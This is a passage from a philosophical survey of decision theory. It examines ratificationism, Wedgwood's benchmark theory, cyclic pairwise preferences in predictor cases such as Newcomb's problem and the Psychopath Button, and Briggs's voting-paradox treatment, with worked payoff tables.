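Supposing that the agent chooses an option means looking only at the column in which the predictor foresaw it. The EDT values are therefore 5 for x, 10 for y and 1 for z. In its own column, x pays more than either alternative. In the y column, z pays 11 while y pays 10, so y fails against z. In the z column, x pays 2 while z pays 1, so z fails against x. The rule gives these results:

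| Menu | Ratifiable options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x and y | y (10 against 5) |
| y, z | z | z |
| x, z | x | x |
| x, y, z | x | x |

The agent prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. It also violates contraction consistency, because it chooses x from the full menu but not from {x, y}. Adding z to the smaller menu makes the agent switch from y to x, which lowers its payoff from 10 to 5, even though it doesn't choose z.

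EDT alone always ranks y first, x second and z third. CDT with fixed probabilities for the three predictions would also give a transitive ranking. The cycle comes from combining the ratifiability test with EDT, because which options pass the test depends on which alternatives are present, while the EDT values do not.

A defender could drop the second step and let the agent choose any ratifiable option. Both options in {x, y} would then be acceptable, which would remove the cycle and restore contraction consistency. But the agent could take x and get 5 when y would have given it 10. Its pairwise preferences would still not be fully transitive, since it would prefer x to z and z to y without preferring x to y.

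### Ahmed's second button

Ahmed used transitivity to defend pressing the button. Call Egan's button A, and add a button B that also kills all psychopaths. Pressing B costs a small fee but is no sign that the agent is a psychopath. With a fee of 1, the utilities are:

| Option | Agent is a psychopath | Agent is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

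A is better than B in both states. B is better than refraining, because the agent is confident that it isn't a psychopath and pressing B doesn't change this. If refraining is better than A, as Egan's intuition suggests, the preferences form a cycle. *Push the Button* (Ahmed 2012) argues that this violation of transitivity is untenable, so that the intuition must be wrong and CDT survives Egan's example.

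Schwarz answers that the value of pressing A depends on what else is available. If the only options are A and B, an agent that follows CDT presses A, concludes that it is probably a psychopath, and expects −90. If the options are A and refraining, it settles at the balance described above, where A is worth 0. The argument works only if the agent's beliefs stay the same from menu to menu, and Schwarz thinks they shouldn't, because what an agent expects to do depends on its options.

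On this account, the agent prefers A to B and B to refraining, but is undecided between refraining and A, so its preferences are intransitive but not cyclic. The two-step rule produces the full cycle because it favours refraining over A. When all three options are available, none is ratifiable, so the rule picks B for its EDT value of about 9. The agent then pays a fee for no benefit, since A is better than B by 1 whether or not the agent is a psychopath.

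### When the only ratifiable option is the worst

Ratifiability can also select a poor option. Gallow retells a case that Skyrms published in 1984. An agent may take one of three shells, and a perfect predictor has filled them as follows:

| Option | F predicted | G predicted | H predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| H | 0 | 10 | 9 |

If the agent takes F, there is nothing under the other shells, so F is ratifiable. If it takes either G or H, it would have got 1 more from the other of the two, so neither is ratifiable. The test therefore allows only F, even though an agent that takes F gets 1 and an agent that takes G or H is certain to get 9. The two-step rule leads to the same bad choice, because it excludes unratifiable options whenever a ratifiable one exists.

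Anil Gupta gave Egan a case with the same structure. Cigar smokers tend to have a condition that would make cigarettes better for them, and cigarette smokers tend to have one that would make cigars better. Not smoking would be worse for both groups, but it is best for non-smokers. Only not smoking is ratifiable, but that alone gives someone inclined to smoke no reason to stop. Egan concluded that cases like this refute every form of ratificationism, the view that rational choices must be ratifiable.

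Johan Gustafsson disputed that conclusion in *A Note in Defence of Ratificationism* (2011), where he developed a new version that he argued gives the right recommendations in both Gupta's case and the Psychopath Button. One way to get such results is to apply the test to groups of options. A group passes if, whichever member the agent supposes it will choose, nothing outside the group looks better than that member. G and H pass together because the only reason to abandon either one is to take the other. Suppose the agent considers only the passing groups that contain no smaller passing group, and chooses the member with the highest EDT value. It then takes G or H in Skyrms's case and does not press Egan's button.

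Testing groups doesn't remove the cycle in the x-y-z table. With all three options available, x alone is the only smallest group that passes. On each pair, the smallest groups that pass are the single options that were ratifiable before, so the agent still chooses y over x, z over y, and x over z. This repair therefore answers Gupta's objection but not the one based on transitivity.

Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* proposes a different repair, which treats being undecided as an option. In Skyrms's case, an agent evenly undecided between G and H thinks each prediction equally likely, so G and H are each worth 9.5 and F is worth 1. The undecided state is ratifiable and has a higher EDT value than F. The Psychopath Button also gains a ratifiable option, the state in which the agent leans 90% towards refraining. Among ratifiable states, Schwarz favours the one with the highest EDT value,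 which lets the agent go straight to the best resting point instead of the one nearest to where its deliberation began.

Schwarz isn't fully convinced by his own proposal. A predictor could punish indecision severely, just as Ahmed's coin carries a fee, and some agents may dislike being undecided. The proposal works best for agents that can remain undecided without being worse off, and it is unclear whether every rational agent can.

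There are still reasons to want some form of the requirement. Podgorski attributes its appeal to the oddity of going through with an act that looks wrong at the moment of decision. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, adds an argument about free evidence. Looking at such evidence is sometimes itself a sign of bad news, and both EDT and CDT may then forbid an agent to look. Under plausible assumptions, a minimal ratificationist version of CDT avoids this result.

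These arguments support taking account of what a choice reveals, but an agent can do that without a pass-or-fail test. The test treats G's shortfall of 1 from H in Skyrms's case the same as a shortfall of 90 from pressing Egan's button. Wedgwood instead averages how far each option lies above or below a benchmark in each state, weighting each state by its probability given that option.

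## Benchmark theory

Wedgwood wanted a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does, and not pressing the button in Egan's example, as EDT does. His benchmark theory follows EDT in weighting each state by its probability given that the agent chooses the option, and follows CDT in ignoring whether one state is better or worse than another.

In each state s, the theory sets a benchmark b(s) somewhere between the worst and the best payoff on the menu. An option's score is the average amount by which it beats or misses the benchmark:

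B(X) = Σ P(s | X) · [u(X, s) − b(s)]

The agent chooses the option with the highest score. When there are two options, Wedgwood puts the benchmark halfway between their payoffs in each state.

Multiplying out the formula gives

B(X) = V(X) − Σ P(s | X) · b(s)

An option's score is therefore its EDT value minus the benchmark the agent should expect if it chooses that option. When the choice gives no evidence about the state, the benchmark cancels out, as it did for expected regret, and the theory agrees with both EDT and CDT. In the three-act table, it selects C whatever the benchmark is.

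In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see $1,000 in one box. The other box is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent is certain that the prediction is correct:

| Option | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
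| Benchmark | 1,000,500 | 500 |

Taking the opaque box scores 1,000,000 − 1,000,500 = −500, and taking both scores 1,000 − 500 = +500. The million does not affect the result because it raises the benchmark as much as it raises the payoffs.

In the Psychopath Button, the benchmark is −45 if the agent is a psychopath and 5 if it isn't. Pressing scores −90 + 45 = −45, and refraining scores 0 − 5 = −5, so the agent refrains. The traveller avoiding Death also gets a definite answer, because Aleppo scores −1 and Damascus −4 whatever he expects himself to do.

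### Why only differences within a state should count

Wedgwood takes his argument from a conversation in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that the trouble had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf replies that people can decide only what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood identifies this "time" with the state. Frodo is in a bad state and nothing he does can put him in a better one, so the best he can do is choose an option at least as good as any other in that state. How well his options would have turned out in a better state is irrelevant to this choice.

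Someone who doesn't know the state has to make some comparisons across states. Wedgwood lets the agent compare only one option's lead in the first state with the other option's lead in the second, not how good the two states are to be in. CDT already meets this condition, because adding a million to every payoff in one state doesn't change CDT's ranking of the options. Milnor called this property column linearity. EDT lacks it, and recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because $1,000,000 in one state is more than $1,000 in the other.

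The use of conditional probabilities needs a separate argument, which Wedgwood makes by comparing choosing with believing. It may be true that it is raining and that Ann doesn't believe it is raining. But if Ann came to believe both parts of that claim, the second part would be false. She shouldn't believe the claim even if her evidence strongly supports it, so she should be guided by how probable it is on the supposition that she believes it. Wedgwood argues that an agent should likewise judge an option by what is probable on the supposition that it chooses that option.

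Each argument is plausible on its own, but the two ideas fit together awkwardly. Under CDT, A's expected lead over B and B's expected lead over A are the same number with opposite signs, because CDT calculates both with the same probabilities. Benchmark theory calculates A's lead with the probabilities given A and B's lead with the probabilities given B. Both leads may then be negative, as in the Psychopath Button, and the agent has to choose the option with the smaller shortfall.

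Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, gives a variant in which the theory recommends pressing the button. Suppose that killing all psychopaths is worth 100 instead of 10 to an agent that isn't one. The benchmarks become −45 and 50, so pressing still scores −45, but refraining now scores −50. The agent therefore presses, although it is certain that anyone who does so is a psychopath and will die. If this certainty is a good reason not to press in the original case, it is hard to see why a larger prize for non-psychopaths should matter. A defender can answer that an agent that refrains gives up 100 that it could safely have had. That answer is consistent with Gandalf's principle, but it abandons much of the intuition that counted against CDT.

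Both leads may also be positive. Bassett criticized benchmark theory in 2015 with a case of this kind. *Tournament Decision Theory* gives an example with the same structure. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would take box A, he put $10,000 in it and left box B empty. If he foresaw B, he put $1,000 in box B, left box A empty, and also paid $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account. With a reliable predictor, A scores $5,000 and B scores $500, so benchmark theory requires A. EDT favours B, and Bassett thinks either choice is rational.

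Podgorski doubts that this counts against A, since the only reason to choose B seems to be that doing so would be good news about the bank account. But the case for A also relies on news. Each box is the better choice in the state where the predictor foresaw it, and the agent can't affect which state that is. The theory recommends A because choosing it is a sign of being in the state where the boxes differ more in value. Gandalf's principle explains why an agent shouldn't try to be in a richer state, but not why the agent should favour a state where more depends on its choice.

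### The best payoff, the worst payoff or the average

Wedgwood also considers two more extreme benchmarks. If the benchmark is the best payoff in each state, the agent minimizes expected regret. If it is the worst payoff, the agent maximizes what he calls relief, the amount by which an option beats the worst alternative. Both rules use probabilities given the option, so expected regret no longer has to agree with expected utility. The table compares these benchmarks with the average and includes Skyrms's nice demon, who pays 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, but only if he predicted that act.

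| Case and option | Expected regret | Expected relief | Score with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: opaque box | 1,000 | 0 | −500 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | 0 | 1,000 | +500 |
| Button: press | 90 | 0 | −45 |
| Button: refrain | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Demon: first act | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Demon: second act | 0 | 2 | +1 |

Measured by relief alone, pressing and refraining are equally good, because either would turn out to be the worse option once the agent had chosen it. This ignores how much worse it would be. Measured by regret alone, the demon's two acts are equally good because each is the best option if chosen, regardless of how much better it is than the alternative. Wedgwood regards both omissions as mistakes, and using the average as the benchmark avoids them. With two options, the score is half the difference between expected relief and expected regret.

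*Tournament Decision Theory* says that the benchmark's position hardly matters with only two options. The ties in the table show that it can matter, although all three benchmarks favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### How terrible options distort the average

The obvious extension to larger menus is to use the average payoff of all the options in each state. This works well in Skyrms's case of the three shells, where the only ratifiable option is the worst one. F scores 2/3, while G and H each score 7/3, so the agent takes one of the two good shells.

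But real menus contain many dreadful options, and each of them enters the average. As Wedgwood notes, a person could always commit a crime that is certain to lead to arrest, or give all her money to the politician she most despises. Nobody considers these options, and their availability shouldn't affect a choice between two sensible ones.

His example has two boxes, Left and Right. If the predictor foresaw Left, there is $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If the predictor foresaw Right, there is $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right. When these are the only options, Left scores −10 and Right scores −250, so the agent takes Left. Wedgwood accepts this verdict but reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not. When he adds a large number of insane options, Right scores higher than Left.

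If each extra option is worth the same in both states, adding one leaves Left ahead, but adding two puts Right ahead, however good or bad they are. Such options bring the benchmarks in different states closer together. With enough of them, the benchmark is almost the same in every state, so the agent subtracts nearly the same amount from every option's EDT value and ranks the options as EDT does.

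In Newcomb's problem, a single extra option is enough. Suppose the agent may also walk away with nothing:

| Option | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 333,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 667 |
| Take neither | 0 | 0 | below 0 |
| Benchmark | 667,000 | 333 | |

The agent now takes only the opaque box, although taking both pays $1,000 more in each state. So without some correction, the theory loses the result it was supposed to share with CDT.

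### Filtering the menu

Wedgwood's correction is to remove some options before calculating the benchmark. The agent drops any option they are virtually certain never to choose and any dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The benchmark is then the average of the remaining options. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates every other option, so it is the only one left.

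He defends the second filter by pointing out that a dominated option does badly by the theory's own standard. It loses a two-way comparison with the option that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities, as long as none is zero.

Schwarz objects that the theory sometimes recommends dominated options, so it can't justify removing them in advance. In his example, the agent may press a red button, a green button or neither. Her twin faces the same choice in another room, and she is confident that they will choose alike. The payoffs in dollars depend on both choices:

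| Option | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
| Green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Benchmark | 40 | 30 | 100 |

If the twin is certain to make the same choice, pressing red scores 5 − 40 = −35, pressing green scores 0 − 30 = −30, and pressing neither button scores 60 − 100 = −40. Unfiltered benchmark theory therefore recommends green. But pressing neither button guarantees $60, and green always pays less.

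The filter removes green, but the result is still strange. With only red and neither on the menu, the benchmarks are 32.5 if the twin presses red and 130 if the twin presses neither. Red now scores −27.5 and neither scores −70. The agent presses red and expects $5, when she could have had $60 for certain. Red ranks higher because it falls $55 short of the alternative, whereas pressing neither falls $140 short. Anyone who accepts Wedgwood's verdict on Left and Right has reason to accept this one, but this case shows the drawback of that reasoning more clearly.

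*Tournament Decision Theory* objects that the filter reverses the order of explanation. It argues that people can safely ignore absurd options because a sensible procedure would never choose them and including them would make no difference. The paper also notes that EDT would give the right answer in Newcomb's problem if allowed the same filter.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs pointed out in 2010 that a tiny change can get an option past the filter. Podgorski illustrates this with a traveller who may go to Aleppo, Damascus or Babylon. If Death predicted Babylon, his relatives will catch the traveller anywhere:

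| Option | Aleppo predicted | Damascus predicted | Babylon predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 | −266 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 | −366 |
| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Babylon has the highest score, but the other cities dominate it, so the filter removes it and the traveller goes to Aleppo. If dying in Babylon when Death has predicted it were very slightly less unpleasant, so that it was worth just over −1, nothing would dominate Babylon and it would win easily. A tiny improvement would therefore turn an option that the traveller shouldn't even consider into the one he must choose.

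The other filter doesn't help much, because a traveller who hasn't made up his mind may not be certain that he won't go to Babylon. Wedgwood could assume that rational agents are always certain they will avoid irrational options, but Schwarz replies that the rest of decision theory would then be redundant.

Schwarz also gives a case where no option is close to being dominated. The setup is the same as before, with the agent's twin likely to choose as she does:

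| Option | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 5 | −40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Benchmark | 5 | 5 | −10 | |

Red is the only ratifiable option and has the highest EDT value. Yet benchmark theory recommends pressing neither, which is almost certain to pay nothing when red would have paid 10. This happens because green's payoff of −40 lowers the benchmark in the last column, so getting nothing there looks like a success. Without the green button, red would score 5 and pressing neither would score −5.

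The filter can also remove a good option. Ahmed's second button, B, costs a small fee to press, but pressing it is no sign that the agent is a psychopath. If the only alternative is to refrain, an agent confident that it isn't a psychopath presses B and gains about 9. If Egan's button, A, is also available, the filter drops B because A dominates it. The agent then compares A with refraining, rejects A, and gets nothing.

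Bassett argued that the ban on weakly dominated options, those that are sometimes worse than some alternative and never better, lacks a good motivation and may conflict with game theory. An equilibrium may include a weakly dominated strategy, because the player may be sure that the states in which it does worse won't occur.

Wedgwood also sketches a more elaborate procedure. After applying the filters, the agent tries the average of every subset of the remaining options as a benchmark. The agent rejects any option that does not come out on top under at least one of these benchmarks, then repeats the process until no more options can be rejected. But a subset may contain just one option. In the Psychopath Button, using the payoffs of pressing as the benchmark gives pressing a score of 0 and refraining a score of −10, so the theory no longer rejects pressing. Requiring each subset to have at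 least two members would solve this problem, but the procedure would then be the same as the simple one when only two options remain.

### The three-box cycle

Benchmark theory can also produce cyclic preferences. Wedgwood's example has three boxes and two states:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Probability of state 1, given the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 900 | 0.1 |
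| B | 2,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 1,800 | 0.9 |

When only A and B are on the menu, the benchmarks are 1,000 and 450. A scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = 305, and B scores −305. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these results:

| Menu | Benchmarks | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1,000 and 450 | A 305, B −305 | A |
| B, C | 1,000 and 900 | B −710, C −810 | B |
| A, C | 0 and 1,350 | A −405, C 45 | C |

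The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Regret theory produces such a cycle only when Q is convex. Benchmark theory uses plain differences, but they don't cancel here because choosing C indicates a different state from choosing A or B.

On the full menu, the average benchmarks are about 667 and 900. A scores −67, C scores −510 and B scores −677, so the agent would choose A. But C weakly dominates A, since both yield nothing in state 1 and C yields twice as much as A in state 2. Wedgwood's filter therefore removes A, and the agent chooses B over C.

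The agent chooses B from all three boxes but A from {A, B}, which violates contraction consistency. The filter rejects A because A loses to C, and the agent then chooses B, even though B loses to A. Wedgwood's defence of the filter relies on the fact that a dominated option always loses to the option that dominates it. A weakness in this defence is that A's loss to C has no bearing on how A compares with B.

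### Is a ranking within one menu enough?

Wedgwood accepts that his theory violates contraction consistency and says that this "casts no doubt whatsoever" on the theory. An agent choosing between A and B is in a different situation from one that could also have chosen C, and nobody can be in both situations. If the right choice depends on how the available options compare with each other, it may change when those options change. A deliberating agent needs a ranking of the options it actually has, and benchmark theory always provides one without cycles.

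He adds a weaker principle that his theory does satisfy: an agent that considers only some of its options should rank them as it would if it considered them all. The theory satisfies this principle because the benchmarks depend on the whole menu, even when the agent is comparing just two options. Under Handfield's distinction, benchmark theory satisfies transitivity on a fixed menu but not super-transitivity.

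This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the cycle makes the theory incoherent, but it is less effective against the other objections. Schwarz agrees that new options can sometimes reasonably change how an agent ranks the old ones. He objects that benchmark theory lets them do so in cases where they clearly shouldn't, as when the green button makes the agent give up 10 for nothing. Pointing out that the two menus differ doesn't explain why the difference should matter.

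Bassett makes the related objection that the theory is committed to both accepting and rejecting the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wedgwood introduces the filters because the mere availability of a terrible option shouldn't affect a choice between sensible ones, yet he defends the three-box cycle by saying that availability does matter. He answers that only options worth taking seriously may affect a choice between others. That would reconcile the two claims if he had a reliable way to identify those options, but the filters admit Babylon after a trivial improvement and exclude Ahmed's second button, which may be the agent's best option.

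The weaker principle is also demanding. To compare A with B, the agent must already know every other option on the menu and which of them to take seriously. If the agent discovers another option while deliberating, it may have to start again.

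## Choosing among three options whose pairwise verdicts form a cycle

Pairwise preferences can cycle even when a decision theory contains no benchmark. Gallow shows this with a decision he calls Utility Cycle. An agent may take one of three boxes, each of which may be empty or hold $100 or a bill for $100. A predictor has already guessed which box the agent will take, and the guess settled the contents:

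| Option | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Whichever box the agent takes, there is an 80% chance that the predictor guessed that box and a 10% chance for each of the other two. The game is like rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who usually makes the same move as the agent.

### Why every pair has a winner

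If the agent supposes that it will take A, then B has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = 70. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Supposition | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes A | 0 | 70 | −70 |
| It takes B | −70 | 0 | 70 |
| It takes C | 70 | −70 | 0 |

Causal decision theorists disagree about decisions in which each option looks worse once the agent supposes that it will choose it, as in Death in Damascus. Gallow's argument needs only a weaker principle, which he calls Minimal CDT. It applies when there are two options and X has the higher utility whichever one the agent supposes it will take:

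U(X | X) > U(Y | X) and U(X | Y) > U(Y | Y)

In that case, X is the only rational choice. Gallow lists Wedgwood, Skyrms, Arntzenius, Joyce and Podgorski among those who accept this principle, despite their other disagreements.

Suppose that C is unavailable. The predictor may still have wrongly guessed C, so the figures in the first two rows stay the same. B is better than A by 70 in both rows, so the agent must take B. Similarly, when only B and C are available, C is better than B by 70 in both relevant rows, and when only A and C are available, A is better than C by the same amount in both relevant rows. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

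EDT avoids the cycle because it values each box on the assumption that the agent takes it. All three values are 0, so an agent that follows EDT is indifferent on every menu.

### Paying for a box that was free

The cycle can cost the agent money. Suppose that an assistant fetches the box, and that the prediction concerns the box the assistant finally takes. The agent asks for A. The assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, and adds that C is no longer available and the agent's answer will be final. If a is the probability that the agent keeps A, then:

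U(keep A) = 70a − 70

U(switch to B) = 70a − 60

Switching is better by 10 for every value of a, so the agent pays to switch, even though it could have asked for B at the start and paid nothing.

Asking for B wouldn't have helped, because the assistant would then have offered C for $60. An agent that asked for C would have paid to switch to A. Even if the agent knows all this in advance, no opening request prevents the payment. The box it ends up with is worth $0 on average, so it loses $60 on average.

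Defenders of CDT can't explain this loss, as they do in Newcomb's problem, by saying that the predictor offers other people more. An agent indifferent between the boxes would face the same boxes and the same assistant, and would never pay. Whatever the prediction, the CDT agent would be $60 better off asking for the final box at the start and refusing to switch.

The agent will even pay to change the order in which it is offered its options. Suppose that if it pays nothing, it is offered A first, and if it declines, it chooses between B and C. If it pays $60, it is offered B first, and if it declines, it chooses between A and C. Without paying, it would take A, because it knows that after declining A it would choose C, which it likes less than A. After paying, it would take B, because it knows that after declining B it would choose A, which it likes less than B. Its first decision is therefore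 between A for nothing and B for $60, and it pays. It could have had B for nothing by not paying, declining A and then choosing B.

These sequences also violate a principle about planning. If an agent may pass over X in a single choice among X, Y and Z, it should be allowed to decline X when that leads to a choice between Y and Z, provided it expects to stay rational, keep its desires and learn nothing unexpected. If the agent may choose B from all three boxes, it may pass over A, but it must take A when A is offered first. If it may not choose B, it may pass over B (as long as some box is permissible), but it must take B when B is offered first.

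### Whether the third box changes the choice

The agent also seems to violate contraction consistency because its pairwise preferences form a cycle. Gallow replies that the principle applies only when the smaller decision is part of the larger one. He gives the same defense of the diner who switches to beer when the boss also offers whiskey.

Adding box C doesn't change what A and B pay in any state, or what choosing either one indicates about the prediction. Gallow therefore needs another way to distinguish the decisions. He considers requiring the agent's probabilities of choosing A and B to be the same on both menus, but then the principle would apply only if the agent were certain not to take C. He also considers requiring the probabilities of the predictions to match, but these shift as the agent deliberates, so it would end up facing a different decision from the one it began with.

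His solution, No New Cycles, is that a smaller decision is not part of a larger one if the larger one adds an option that forms a cycle of rational pairwise preferences with the old ones. He argues that adding C gives the agent a new reason to prefer A to B, because A is better than C and C is better than B. Without C, the agent has reason only to prefer B to A.

The revised principle still rules out some choices. Suppose box F holds $50 if the predictor foresaw F, box G holds $60 if it foresaw G, and each box is otherwise empty. The predictions are 80% reliable. An agent that follows CDT and initially thinks it is equally likely to take either box values F at $25 and G at $30. If someone adds an exact copy of F and the agent gives each of the three boxes a probability of 1/3, F rises to $30 and G falls to $24. The revised principle rules out this reversal because there is no cycle among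 the options.

Still, the defence has two weaknesses. An agent choosing between A and B alone already knows that it would take A over C and C over B, and it isn't clear why those facts should count as a reason only when C is available. No New Cycles also refers to *rational* preferences, so it can show that someone who already accepts the pairwise verdicts may keep a form of contraction consistency, but not that the verdicts are rational.

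It also doesn't recover the $60, as Gallow acknowledges. He compares this loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal and together they ruin the pasture. An agent that can't bind its later choices is like a series of separate agents, each choosing rationally at its own time. If rationality requires people to stick to their plans, followers of both CDT and EDT can avoid such losses.

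The comparison with herders fits in one respect. An agent that could commit to a whole plan would see that asking for B and refusing to switch gets it the same box as asking for A and then switching, and saves $60. But herders have competing interests and would all benefit from an enforceable limit, whereas the agent's earlier and later selves want the same thing, and the earlier self may refuse a limit. If the agent has asked for A and can commit only to keeping it, it must compare A with B for $60. Paying for B is better by 10 on either supposition, so the agent leaves its later self free to pay.

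### Letting the choice depend on what the agent expects

Minimal CDT doesn't determine which box to take when all three are available. Ordinary CDT does, but the choice depends on the probability the agent assigns to taking each box. If the agent assigns probabilities a, b and c to taking boxes A, B and C, the boxes' utilities are 70(c − b), 70(a − c) and 70(b − a), respectively.

An agent that expects to take A should take B, and once it expects to take B, it should take C. The three utilities are equal only if the agent thinks it is equally likely to take each box.

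In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) criticize theories on which what people "subjectively ought" to do sometimes depends on what they believe they will do. They call this feature Decision Dependence. What a person subjectively ought to do depends on how the person believes the world to be. For example, a hungry guest who doesn't know that the hors d'oeuvres contain botulism subjectively ought to eat them.

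Utility Cycle is self-frustrating because settling on a box makes another look better. Other decisions are self-reinforcing, as in an example from Gallow. A fairy godmother has left a cake in Aleppo or Damascus, wherever she predicted the traveller would go. She is right 60% of the time if he goes to Aleppo and 90% of the time if he goes to Damascus. CDT recommends Aleppo if he is more than 80% confident that he will go there, and Damascus if he is less confident. But he can change this probability by forming an intention, so it is strange for the rational choice to depend on it. He might also be a follower of EDT who was always going to choose Damascus, in which case his initial confidence is no evidence of where the cake is.

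Hare and Hedden's sharpest case against CDT, which *Tournament Decision Theory* summarizes, has three crates and a perfectly reliable demon:

| Option | Crate 1 predicted | Crate 2 predicted | Crate 3 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate 2 | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent supposes that it will take crate 1, crate 2 is better, and if it supposes that it will take crate 2, crate 3 is better. Only crate 3 is ratifiable, because every crate is empty if the demon predicted crate 3, so no other crate is better. Hare and Hedden argue that a rational agent that follows CDT and understands itself would never choose an unratifiable option. It would therefore have to take crate 3, which it knows will be empty.

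The usual defence of CDT fits this case less well than Newcomb's problem, because crate 3 is 1,000 worse than crate 1 if the demon foresaw crate 1. Hare and Hedden raise parallel objections to some moral views, such as those that give special weight to a person's own children, in cases where the choice determines who those children will be.

A theory can avoid Decision Dependence by using only the probabilities of the states given each option, because these don't change with the agent's confidence that it will choose that option. The theory must then combine several suppositions, and different options may be best under different suppositions.

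### Options as voters

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs (2010) treats this choice as an election. The options are the candidates, and the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option it might choose. In Utility Cycle, each row of the table of suppositions is a ballot. The voter who took A gives 0 to A, 70 to B and −70 to C.

Briggs proves that no decision rule can satisfy two plausible conditions. Podgorski restates them for rules that place all the options in a single ranking:

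- Unanimity: if U(X | Z) is at least as high as U(Y | Z) for every option Z, and higher for at least one, then X ranks above Y.
- Self-sovereignty: if the ballots of X and Y are the same in two decisions, then X ranks above Y in one exactly when it does in the other.

Utility Cycle is enough to show the conflict. The A and B voters both prefer B to A, and only the C voter disagrees. If the C voter's ballot instead gave 0 to every box, no voter would prefer A to B and two would prefer B to A, so by unanimity B would rank above A. The A and B voters' ballots are the same in both cases, so by self-sovereignty B must also rank above A in the original decision. The same argument places C above B and A above C, but no ranking can satisfy all three requirements.

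Each theory violates one of the conditions. EDT uses only the value each voter gives to its own option, so it satisfies self-sovereignty, but it violates unanimity in Newcomb's problem, where both voters prefer M. Benchmark theory without its filter also satisfies self-sovereignty and violates unanimity. CDT weights each option's ballot by the probability that the agent will choose that option. If no option has a probability of zero, CDT satisfies unanimity, but other options' ballots can change how it ranks A and B.

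An example from Podgorski shows how badly this can turn out. A traveller gives these values to three cities, and Death's prediction is almost certain to be right:

| Option | Aleppo predicted | Damascus predicted | Babylon predicted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −1,500 |

Without Babylon, adding up the votes favours Aleppo by 1,200 to 1,000. Damascus wins if Babylon is included, even though Babylon is terrible in every case. Causal decision theory gives the same rankings if the traveller initially thinks he is equally likely to choose each available city.

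Wedgwood can answer Briggs with his filter, which removes dominated options before the agent calculates any benchmark. If the predictor is perfect, this prevents the agent from choosing an option when every voter prefers another. But the filter violates self-sovereignty. In the original Utility Cycle, no option is dominated and all three boxes score 0. In the altered version, only C's ballot changes, but B now dominates A, so the filter removes A and breaks the tie between them. Wedgwood can accept this because he thinks the ranking of two options may depend on the rest of the menu. That doesn't answer Briggs's rejoinder that a tiny improvement can get an option past the filter.

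Some voting paradoxes disappear if voters report how strongly they prefer each candidate. Readers in an online discussion of Briggs's paper asked whether the same was true of its result. It isn't, because the proof already works with ballots that contain exact utilities.

Podgorski proves that if a rule scores every option, and its ranking of A and B depends only on the four utilities that A's and B's voters give to A and B, then only U(A | A) and U(B | B) can matter. Suppose there is a third option C, and A's and C's voters both give the same value to A and C. The rule must then rank A and C equally, so both must compare with B in the same way. But B's voter may value A and C differently, and A's and C's voters may value B differently, so none of those values can matter. This leaves only the EDT values, U(A | A) and U(B | B). In Utility Cycle the EDT values are all 0, so such a rule would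 have to be indifferent between A and B even when they are the only boxes.

Briggs thinks such conflicts are unusual. The "tickle defence" holds that agents can usually observe their own inclinations before they act. If those inclinations reveal everything that the choice would reveal about the state, all the ballots are identical and every plausible rule gives the same verdict. Gallow replies that agents may not have access to their own beliefs and desires, or may not know how these will lead to a choice. In Utility Cycle, the predictor is also 80% reliable however the agent deliberates, so the ballots still differ after the agent observes its inclinations.

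### Settling each pair separately

Barnett, Podgorski and Gallow all start by comparing two options at a time, using the same margin:

N(X, Y) = [U(X | X) − U(Y | X)] + [U(X | Y) − U(Y | Y)]

X beats Y if this sum is positive. Podgorski compares the calculation to a sport in which two teams play once on each team's home field and add the scores. In Death in Damascus, Aleppo loses by 2 on its own field and wins by 8 on Damascus's, so it wins the match by 6. With two options, this rule agrees with benchmark theory when the benchmark is the average payoff.

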